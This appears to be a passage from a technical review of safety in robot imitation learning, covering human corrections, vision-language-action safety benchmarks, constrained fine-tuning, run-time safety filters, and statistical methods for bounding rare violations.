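Studies from 2026 focus more on the quality of the corrections. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that frequent switching makes it hard for a person to steer, but a long takeover can move the machine far from the states that the policy would visit. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, does not assume that all human corrections are worth copying.

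The moment of takeover is a particular problem because movement around the switch can be hesitant or abrupt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, leaves out much of this movement by training only on short sequences in which the human supplied every action. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), an operator who expects a failure or a safety breach can first return the robot to a position from the last five seconds. This lets the correction start before the error has grown, although it does not undo any damage the robot has already caused.

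Other methods are meant to reduce the need for a supervisor to watch constantly. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a method that calls the supervisor when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force, so that one person can supervise several robots. This suits tasks such as inserting a part, but a robot that must not touch anything needs a warning before contact.

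Earlier corrections may also be better. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares correcting robots before and after an error. Its main comparison with HG-DAgger changes both the timing of the corrections and the training objective, so the study examines each separately in further experiments.

### Assistance for the demonstrator and for the copy

In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) reversed the roles by having an automatic controller supervise people. Twenty participants flew a simulated lunar lander through open space, past moving obstacles and through a narrow passage. The controller had no information about their goal. It took over when the lander came too close to an obstacle. Otherwise, the lander followed the person's command, or received no thrust if that command opposed the controller's.

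People completed 96.0% of their attempts safely with this assistance and 38.5% without it. The researchers then trained a clone on the successful assisted flights and flew it through the narrow passage with and without the controller. The clone failed to avoid the obstacles without the controller, while all the flights shown with it were safe. The size of the controller's effect on the clone is unknown because the paper shows a selection of successful flights and gives no failure rate.

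Neither result shows whether assisted demonstrations produce a safer clone. Testing that would require training a clone on unassisted flights and running it under the same conditions. Such a clone may be impossible to train for the narrow passage, because the ten people who began without assistance never succeeded there. Assistance made it possible to collect demonstrations there, but the clone trained on them still depended on the controller.

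People also flew more slowly with assistance. In open space, successful flights averaged 27 seconds with assistance and 15.5 without, and the assisted flights ended at a third of the speed of the unassisted ones. A policy cloned from the assisted flights would probably learn this slower style.

Each participant made 60 attempts, but attempts by the same person tend to be alike, so 1,200 attempts by 20 people provide less evidence about other users than 1,200 independent attempts would. Practice also affected the results. In the narrow passage, people who had first flown with assistance later succeeded in 18% of their unassisted attempts, compared with none for those who began without it. Broad and colleagues balanced the order of assisted and unassisted flights across two groups of ten. When only one person supervises each method, as in the HACO study, differences in skill or practice can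 be mistaken for differences between methods.

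## Large robot policies trained on demonstrations

Most of the policies in the earlier sections learned a single task, whereas a *vision-language-action model* is one network that can attempt many. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs the robot's movements. Developers train these models in stages, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes. They start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it by behavior cloning on recorded robot demonstrations. Some developers add a stage that uses reinforcement learning or comparisons between runs, and a model trained without that stage is a plain imitation policy.

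Because these models take instructions, researchers can test whether they refuse harmful ones. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a model is given a still image and an instruction and must judge whether the action would be safe. One model, RoboBrain 2.0, rejected 80% of the openly harmful instructions but only 20% of the most deceptive ones. The robot never moves in this test, so a model could pass it and still knock over a glass while setting the table. To measure accidental harm, researchers need to give harmless instructions and have the robot carry them out.

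### What a success rate leaves out

LIBERO and RoboCasa, two widely used collections of simulated tasks, count an episode as a success if the robot reaches the goal before time runs out. A robot that sweeps a salt shaker off the counter on the way still succeeds. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, left the tasks and policies unchanged and checked each run against eight kinds of limit:

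- Three limits cap contact forces at 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms.
- Two protect the object in the gripper, which may not tilt more than 15° in transport or slip by 2 centimeters.
- One forbids moving any other object more than 5 millimeters.
- Two protect the robot from excessive torque in its joints and from hitting itself.

A limit does not apply when the task requires breaking it. For example, the robot is allowed to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

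Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies for 800 episodes each on LIBERO and nine for 900 episodes each on RoboCasa-365, a newer version of RoboCasa. The table shows five of these policies.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Any violation | Success with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 22.4% | 21.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
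| GigaWorld-Policy | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% |

VLA-Adapter had the fewest violations of all 18 policies on LIBERO, but still broke a limit in almost one episode in five. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded nearly twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy but was no safer. OpenVLA's overall violation rate is almost the same as π0.5's, and it seems the safest in the last column only because it fails more often.

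Competence does prevent some harm. In 18,000 of these episodes, covering all 18 policies on LIBERO and four of the nine on RoboCasa-365, 58% of failures contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes. A robot that drops an object or knocks one over often fails the task as well. But much of the pattern arises because hard tasks cause both failures and violations. Among policies tested on the same tasks, the ranking by success only weakly predicted the ranking by safety.

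The violation rates depend on where researchers set the limits. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. The task may require contact that the limits forbid, or none of the policies may have learned to do it safely. *PACT* (2026) uses a different rule for tipping. It counts an object as toppled only if it tilts more than 60° while the gripper is not touching it. Violation rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

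A yes-or-no rule with a contact limit of 200 newtons also counts forces of 201 and 500 newtons as equal violations. Fan and colleagues therefore grade each violation from 0 at the limit to 1 at a fixed severe level, which is 400 newtons for contact, so a force of 300 newtons scores 0.5. Of the nine policies tested on RoboCasa-365, π0 had the lowest rate of successes with a violation (12.3%) but the highest average severity.

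Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure severity by estimating damage. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses health at every step in which the load on it exceeds its threshold:

damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0),

where Λ is larger for fragile objects. Heat, cold and spilled liquid cause damage in a similar way. The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most of which offer a tempting shortcut that risks damage.

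GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, and did so without damage in 8%. It moved an object from a counter to a microwave in only 20% of runs, but caused no damage in those runs. Balaji and colleagues report 30 runs per task, although every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 runs better.

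### Constrained fine-tuning in simulated homes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned an imitation policy called SPOC with a constrained Markov decision process, which limits expected cost while the policy learns to earn reward. A simulated mobile robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and included five hazards:

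- narrow corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly,
- obstacles that the robot has seen earlier but that are now out of view,
- groups of fragile objects near the target,
- objects in precarious positions, such as a knife on the edge of a table, and
- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Hitting something in a corner or touching dangerous equipment adds a cost of 1 at each step. The other three hazards unfold over several steps, so each violation adds a cost of 1 at its last step. Training enforces the cost budget with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the methods described earlier.

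In the table, each cell gives the success rate and the mean cost per episode. FLaRe is reinforcement learning for task success alone.

| Policy | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SPOC) | 43.0%; 13.5 | 86.0%; 10.3 | 14.0%; 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a cost penalty | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

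Constrained fine-tuning had the highest success rate and the lowest cost on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% lower cost than FLaRe. The total cost over the three tasks was 73% lower than that of the imitation policy the method started from. But the imitation policy had neither the cost signal nor the millions of steps of practice, so FLaRe is the better baseline for measuring the constraint's effect.

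FLaRe also shows that better task performance can increase harm. On the combined task, it raised the success rate from 14% to 60.5% but tripled the safety cost, likely in part because a robot that gets further into a task encounters more objects it can damage.

Zhang and colleagues set a loose budget of 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 8.7 for the combined task as calculated from the table. They report their own method's cost on that task as 8.084 in one place and 8.984 in another, so it is unclear whether the policy met even this budget.

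Hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When the researchers trained the same method in single rooms without the five hazards, its cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. A policy trained with a simple penalty in the full scenes had a cost slightly below 5.0.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the constrained policy's safety is largely independent of whether it completes the task. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for the constrained policy. They treat the second as no correlation because it is not significant at the 1% level, but it is significant at the more common 5% level (p = 0.014), so a weaker link probably exists. Tasks that were nearly impossible to complete provide stronger evidence for their conclusion. The constrained policy had a mean cost of 2.2 on these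 tasks, compared with 14.6 for imitation and 71.7 for FLaRe.

Later methods try to improve on SafeVLA. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to estimate which states are still safe. It pursues the task only in those states and focuses on recovery near unsafe ones, instead of always trading reward against cost (the penalty for unsafe behavior). On five benchmarks, its cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes the policy inside a learned video model that predicts the consequences of its actions, so it can practice without causing real harm.

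### When a safety layer helps the task and when it hurts

Researchers can also add a run-time safety filter, or safety layer, to an imitated policy without retraining it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called AEGIS for vision-language-action models. A separate model identifies the obstacle in the scene that is most likely to be in the way. AEGIS then encloses this obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses a control barrier function to keep the two apart.

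To test it, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, near the target object or in the robot's path. This gives 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. A collision does not end the episode, and a run with a collision can still count as a success. π0.5 learned from demonstrations of the original LIBERO tasks. The table shows its results when it controls both the position and rotation of the gripper.

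| Tasks | No collision: alone; with AEGIS | Success: alone; with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0%; 68.0% | 59.3%; 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0%; 76.5% | 60.0%; 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0%; 71.3% | 57.5%; 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5%; 59.8% | 54.3%; 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1%; 68.9% | 57.8%; 67.5% |

On the three sets of shorter tasks, avoiding collisions also raised the success rate. Without the layer, the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which could then block the target. On the Long tasks, the layer prevented many collisions but lowered the success rate by 8 points. Hu and colleagues explain that a correction can move the arm into positions that are rare in the demonstrations, such as higher above the table, and the policy may not recover from there. This is the usual weakness of behavior cloning, except that here the safety layer takes the robot off the expert's path. When the policy controlled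 only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the success rate on the Long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%.

Separate rates for avoiding collisions and completing the task do not show how often the robot did both. With AEGIS, these rates averaged 68.9% and 67.5%, so at least 36.4% of episodes were both successful and free of collisions. Without it, at most 17.1% were, so AEGIS clearly helped overall. On the Long tasks, the share was at least 6.1% with AEGIS and at most 16.5% without it, which leaves open which was better. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) avoids this problem on SafeLIBERO by using the rate of successful episodes without collisions as its main measure. It also adds moving obstacles.

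Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoid covers all of it. The robot still had a collision in 31% of episodes. They attribute most of these collisions to perception errors and some to the rest of the arm, which the layer does not protect. *VLPSA* (2026) protects the whole arm and the object it holds, but takes the identity of the obstacles from the simulator. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), which builds safety into the generation of actions, also takes the obstacles' positions from the simulator. These tests measure how well a method avoids known obstacles, which is easier than avoiding obstacles that a robot must detect with only cameras.

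### Learning from safe demonstrations

Another approach is to train the model only on safe demonstrations, as in the filtered cloning baseline described earlier. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its benchmark has 200 household tasks, each with an original version and four altered ones, and the study covered more than 23,000 episodes. Written rules define violations such as spilling, tipping or doing steps in a dangerous order. A program checks these rules at every step but never intervenes.

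Before the models were trained on these tasks, they committed no violation in 78% to 83% of episodes. These figures overstate their safety, because in many episodes the robot never touched any of the objects in the task. It broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the episodes in which it did touch one.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 8,000 demonstrations that had passed the same safety check. For π0.5, the share of episodes in which the robot touched a task object rose from 41% to 84%, while the violation rate in those episodes fell from 54% to 21%. The violation rate over all episodes, which is the product of these two figures, fell only from 22% to 18%. It reflects little of the improvement because the robot touched objects in about twice as many episodes. *SafeManip* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing violations by the number of occasions on which a rule could have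 been broken.

The fine-tuned policies still completed only 7.5% to 29.8% of episodes safely, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not make them reliable. On two of the six groups of tasks, no policy completed more than 2% of episodes safely.

Cui and colleagues also trained only on safe data, using 19,664 collision-free demonstrations that a motion planner produced and people screened. Their simulated robot has to grasp objects safely, work next to people, and avoid clutter on a table or objects in a person's hand. They tested it on 60 such physical tasks, with ten trials per task for each of three seeds. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure.

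Of the eight models trained in the study, π0.5 did best, averaging 64% success in the physical tests, while OpenVLA averaged 8%. In most of the failures examined, the robot committed no violation but froze, moved back and forth or went for the wrong object. All eight models learned from safe demonstrations, so the study cannot show how much safer they were than they would have been if trained on ordinary ones.

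On one group of tasks, increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 raised π0.5's success rate from 48.9% to 51.3% and lowered its collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. If these rates come from 150 trials each, as in the main results, the difference is only four collisions. The planner, which had exact information about the scene, succeeded without a collision in 87% of trials, showing that much safer behavior was possible.

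A model can also learn from its own safe and unsafe runs. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 runs by π0.5 on one set of LIBERO tasks and paired safe successes with unsafe ones that began in the same state. They trained the model to prefer the safe run in each of 607 pairs. Success labels alone could not have taught it this preference, because both runs in every pair succeeded. Averaged over three seeds, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

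### Changed scenes

Safety can worsen in a new setting even when the success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, the success rate of π0.5 fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. Unfamiliar objects raised the collision rate only to 3.3%.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 66 simulated scenarios. They ran 50 episodes over three seeds for each combination of model, task and setting. Their cost measure starts to rise in a warning zone before the robot breaks a limit, so passing very close to a hot pan adds to the cost even if the robot never touches the pan. Changes to the layout or the camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction. Weaker models also tended to fail dangerously rather than cautiously.

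The gains from constrained fine-tuning mostly remained when the scenes changed. When Zhang and colleagues altered colors, lighting and materials together, their policy's cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 3.2, still about a quarter of the imitation policy's cost in unaltered scenes. In a separate test on 81 unfamiliar types of scene, the constrained policy had a mean cost of 1.0, compared with 14.4 for imitation and 10.5 for FLaRe. It also had the highest success rate of the three.

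The combined task is an exception, because changing only the colors raised the constrained policy's cost to 15.3, slightly more than the imitation policy's 14.0 in unaltered scenes. The constrained policy still completed the task about four times as often, so its cost per completed task was much lower.

### From simulation to a physical arm

There is much less evidence from real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran their policy on a physical robot that had to pick up an object, but they show the result only in videos. On the robot, the policy also received estimated object positions instead of raw camera images, which makes it easier to transfer from simulation. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real Franka arm with two tasks and report that it avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit without AEGIS. Neither group reports how many trials it ran.

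Balaji and colleagues give the clearest numbers, but they tested small imitation policies that receive object positions, not a vision-language-action model. They trained two policies in simulation and ran both on a Franka arm. One learned from demonstrations by people who could not see the damage they caused. The other learned from a larger collection, after the researchers removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy had ten trials at putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and ten at pouring water near a laptop.

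The unfiltered policy behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 trials and the filtered policy in 3 of 20. The unfiltered policy completed the task in 14 trials and the filtered policy in 15, so the safer policy was no less capable. The difference in safety is too large to be chance, but it does not come from filtering alone, because the larger collection also included demonstrations by people who saw a live display of the damage and could work more carefully.

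Two other studies found the problem on physical robots. On a small SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs, even though they could score only two of their eight kinds of limit from video. Peng and colleagues repeated some of their simulated tasks on a Franka arm, which also broke the safety rules, but its failures only partly matched those in simulation.

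## Rare violations and the number of trials needed

Tests on physical robots usually run for only 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. If a policy causes a serious violation once in a thousand runs, a test of this length will almost certainly miss it.

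### What a clean test shows

Suppose a policy violates a limit in a share p of episodes. If the episodes are independent, the probability that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
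|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many episodes. The SAFE-GIL quadrotor had no collisions in 20 flights but could still collide in up to 14% of flights. Even after 3,000 episodes without a violation, the bound is about 0.1%, which may be too high for regular use. At that rate, a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would have a violation every ten days on average.

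Published bounds differ slightly because papers use different conventions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 83.2% as the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8% instead of 14%. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which is also two-sided and puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 28% after no failures in ten trials. For one failure in ten trials, the interval is 2% to 40%.

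All these bounds assume independent episodes, but robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous operation. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates a factory in which a robot does several jobs in a row, each starting from the state the earlier ones left behind. It therefore treats the whole run as the unit of evidence, unless the analysis accounts for the dependence between jobs.

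If each run contains m jobs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is that N jobs are equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 runs of ten jobs and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 jobs are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. If none of the 200 jobs has a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 8%, compared with 1.5% if the jobs were independent.

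The right unit to count also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. A hundred trials without a violation on five new cups are good evidence about those five cups but weak evidence about cups in general. The bounds also do not cover conditions that the test left out, such as poorer lighting or a different room.

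### Why one trained policy says little about the method

Running more episodes with one policy gives a better estimate of how safe that policy is, but not of how safe another policy trained the same way with a different seed will be. The taxi policies described earlier are an extreme case, since 82 of 100 clones were perfect and 18 were not.

Cao and Borrelli's racing results show how misleading a few seeds can be. In their first experiments, they ran the interleaved method at a weight of 10 with three seeds and saw no violations in 360 episodes. Treating those episodes as independent gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the violation rate. They later added three more seeds, one of which had violations in 5 of its 120 episodes, or 4.2%.

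The formula for clean episodes also applies to seeds. If three out of three training runs produce a safe policy, up to 63% of all training runs could still produce an unsafe one. With six out of six, the bound is 39%.

The penalty method at the same weight varied much more. Its six seeds had 8, 25, 12, 73, 18 and 13 violating episodes out of 120, or 20.7% overall. If every seed had the same true rate, these counts would have a standard deviation of about 4, but it was 24. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points if all 720 episodes are treated as independent, but 8.3 points if the six seeds are treated as the independent units. Even an unlimited number of test episodes per seed would reduce the 8.3-point error only to about 8.1, so more training runs would be far more useful than more tests.

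*Physical AI* notes that adding test sites may be more useful than adding seeds when results differ mainly between sites. It also recommends summaries that resist outliers, such as the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is sensible for average performance but not for rare violations, because the dropped results include those of the most dangerous policies. For the interleaved method's six seeds, it would discard the one with five violations.

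A common way to compare two methods across seeds is an exact permutation test. With three seeds a side, it works as follows:

1. Compute the difference in average violations between the two methods.
2. Pool the six results and list every way of assigning three of them to each method. There are 20.
3. Compute the difference for each assignment. If the methods do not differ, all 20 assignments are equally likely.
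4. The p-value is the share of assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

The clearest possible result is that every seed of one method is safer than every seed of the other. Of the 20 possible assignments, one produces this result and another produces the reverse, which is just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/20 = 0.1. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05 no matter how large the difference is or how many episodes each policy ran. The three-seed comparison of SafeQIL with GAIL therefore could not have reached significance under this test on any task.

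The smallest possible p-value falls as seeds are added, to 0.029 with four per method, 0.008 with five and 0.002 with six. With six per method, Cao and Borrelli obtained a p-value of 0.0087 when comparing the interleaved method with the penalty method at an equal number of filter calls. A t-test can give a lower p-value with only three seeds, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and counts such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 2 do not.

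Many robot studies do not meet this standard. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that The Colosseum, a benchmark with hundreds of test sets, used one training seed per baseline and reported no intervals. *Physical AI* cites an audit that found many reported improvements on the LIBERO tasks were not statistically significant.

### Stopping a comparison early

Researchers who compare two policies on a robot see the results one at a time. With an ordinary test, it is a mistake to stop as soon as the new policy is clearly ahead. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time they apply it, checking after every trial raises the total chance well above 5%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result has the same effect.

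Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP, which lets researchers check the results after every trial. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm and the maximum number of trials per policy. If these are 5% and 50 trials, STEP allows the accumulated risk of a false alarm to grow by 0.1 percentage points with each trial. For every trial number, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It makes this set as large as possible while keeping the accumulated risk within the allowance, whatever success rate the two policies share. These calculations are finished before the first trial, so the researcher only has to look up the current counts.

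The table shows when STEP, applied to completed experiments, would have stopped. The allowed false-alarm rate was 5% for the real robots and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56%; 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, real robot | 28%; 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, real robot | 68%; 76% | 100 | No decision |
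| Putting a spoon on a towel, simulation | 8.4%; 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulation | 40.0%; 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube, simulation | 0%; 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

Large differences between policies take few trials to confirm. On the spill task, STEP would have saved 42 of 50 trials per policy, but on the carrot task, 100 trials per policy were not enough to confirm a difference of 8 points. The advertised saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests, not to a fixed number of trials. It matches the result on the cube task, where the better of the two other tests needed 329 trials. On the eggplant task, one of those tests was slightly faster than STEP.

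The cube task is the most relevant to safety because one of its outcomes is rare. STEP needs only a yes or no from each trial, so it can count violations as easily as successes. Distinguishing a violation rate of 3% from zero would take about 225 episodes per policy, and a rate of 0.3% would take roughly ten times as many. Early stopping therefore helps most when one policy is much worse than the other and least when both are nearly safe.

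STEP compares individual policies, not training methods. The two towel-folding policies were saved at different times during one training run, and the spill task tested one policy in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The towel-folding trials used only five starting positions, ten times each, so the result applies mainly to those positions.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends it to ranking policies. Graded scores carry more information per trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a sequential test on such scores reduced the number of hardware trials by about 45%, and that 18 trials could establish a difference that took 80 with a yes-or-no outcome. For safety, the score might be the smallest distance to an obstacle in each run. But a policy with a larger average distance may still crash more often, so this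 test doesn't directly compare crash rates.

Researchers who stop early also need a different kind of interval, because an ordinary 95% interval assumes that they fixed the number of trials in advance. A *confidence sequence* is wider but remains valid whenever they stop.

### Making rare events more frequent

In a simulator, researchers can create dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and then correct for it. This is *importance sampling*. If f(x) is the real probability of a scenario x and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated violation rate is

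p ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ 1[violation in xᵢ] · f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one trip out of 1,000, and the policy hits the pedestrian 10% of the time when this happens, so the true crash rate is 0.01%. Ordinary testing would need about 100,000 trips to produce ten crashes. If the pedestrian steps out in half of the simulated trips, about 200 trips will produce ten crashes. Each crash then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002 / 200, which is again 0.01%.

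The method depends on knowing which conditions lead to crashes. Suppose the same policy also crashes in 0.02% of trips without a pedestrian, for an unforeseen reason. The true crash rate is then 0.03%, but there is a 98% chance that the 100 simulated trips without a pedestrian include no crash. The estimate would usually be about a third of the true rate, and the data would not show the error.

The driving study by Lu and colleagues at Waymo used a simple form of this idea. Their test set contained 1,200 segments from the hardest 1% of driving. Random sampling would require about 120,000 segments to find that many. Because they knew what share of all driving these segments represent, multiplying the failure rate on the test set by that share gives the segments' contribution to the overall failure rate.

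*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding dangerous driving scenarios automatically. The method simulates a batch of highway scenarios, shifts the test distribution toward those that came closest to an accident, and repeats. It then corrects for the shift to estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic. This was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling.

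### Searching for failures

An adaptive search looks for a scenario in which the policy fails, rather than sampling scenarios in known proportions. Nearly all early attempts end without a crash, so crashes alone provide little guidance. The search therefore needs a graded signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, or a prediction of where failure is likely.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed more often. They then used the predictions to choose starting conditions for testing the final version. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The policies were trained with reinforcement learning, but the search does not depend on how a policy was trained.

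A failure found by a search proves that the policy can fail, and developers can use it to fix the policy. Researchers can estimate a failure rate from such failures only if they know how often the conditions that caused them occur in use and how likely the search was to try those conditions. Uesato and colleagues tracked these probabilities, so they could estimate a rate. A search that simply moves toward the worst case doesn't provide them. If it finds 30 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the crash rate in normal use is still unknown and could be 3% or one in a million, because the search selected dangerous conditions.

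The number of failures found is also a poor way to compare policies. A search trained on one policy's weaknesses will find more failures in that policy than in another with different weaknesses. The nuPlan scenarios in Test14-hard are biased against PDM-Closed in this way. A search that finds no failures doesn't support the bounds for clean tests either, because its attempts are not a random sample of normal use.

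### Training for the worst episodes

Some imitation methods try to make bad episodes rarer or milder, which matching the expert's average behavior does not ensure. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Lacotte and colleagues, proves that if two policies differ by δ in the states and actions they visit, their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, can differ by at least δ/α. For the worst 10% of episodes, the difference in CVaR can therefore be at least ten times δ.

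Santara and colleagues addressed the problem in *RAIL*, short for risk-averse imitation learning. Their method adds a term to GAIL's training objective:

minimize GAIL's objective + λ · CVaR(total cost of an episode).

The true cost is unknown, so the cost in this formula comes from GAIL's classifier. The policy then concentrates on its least expert-like episodes.

Santara and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. They gave both methods the same demonstrations and ran 50 test episodes per policy. The table shows the CVaR of the true cost over the worst 10% of episodes. The true cost is the negative of the task reward, so lower numbers are better.

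| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| Cheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks and a better tail than the expert on three. But the worst 10% of 50 episodes is only five episodes, so on the hopper task, one more early fall that lowered an episode's reward by 2,500 points would change the CVaR by 500. Santara and colleagues also reported no measure of variation between training runs and chose λ separately for each task.

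Lacotte and colleagues raised three objections. First, they used the same GAIL program and did not see the poor tail that Santara and colleagues had reported. They added that a heavy tail would be surprising on these tasks, because the simulated physics is deterministic and only the policy's own actions vary. Second, part of the gradient in the RAIL paper appeared to be wrong, and they corrected it for their own comparison. Third, RAIL's objective compares the policy's worst episodes with the expert's average behavior, so it ignores how much risk the expert took.

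Their own method, RS-GAIL, compares the policy's tail with the expert's tail. They added random noise to the actions in two of the tasks and to the costs in the other two to make the tasks suitable for measuring risk. They trained every method with ten seeds on 100 demonstrations. GAIL's original tests used about 1 to 20, but a method that learns from the tail needs more because most episodes fall outside it. The next table shows CVaR over the worst 30% of episodes, averaged over the last 100 policies of each training run, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower is again better.

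| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL had the best average on every task, but its interval overlaps GAIL's on every task except cart-pole and the walker, and RAIL's on every task except cart-pole. None of the learned policies matched the expert's tail. On the pendulum, the CVaR of all three was much closer to a random policy's (1,812) than to the expert's.

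Lacotte and colleagues report clearer differences when they average only the ten best of the last 100 policies. That selection uses the true cost, which an imitation learner does not have, and it favors methods whose policies vary a lot. On cart-pole, this selection improved GAIL's CVaR from −109 to −258, which put GAIL ahead of RAIL.

### Matching the whole distribution

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, identify two limits of both methods. Matching the mean and one CVaR value does not constrain the rest of the distribution, so a policy that matches the worst 30% may still differ in the worst 1%. Both methods also train policies that act on the current state alone, while a person's choices may depend on how the episode has gone so far.

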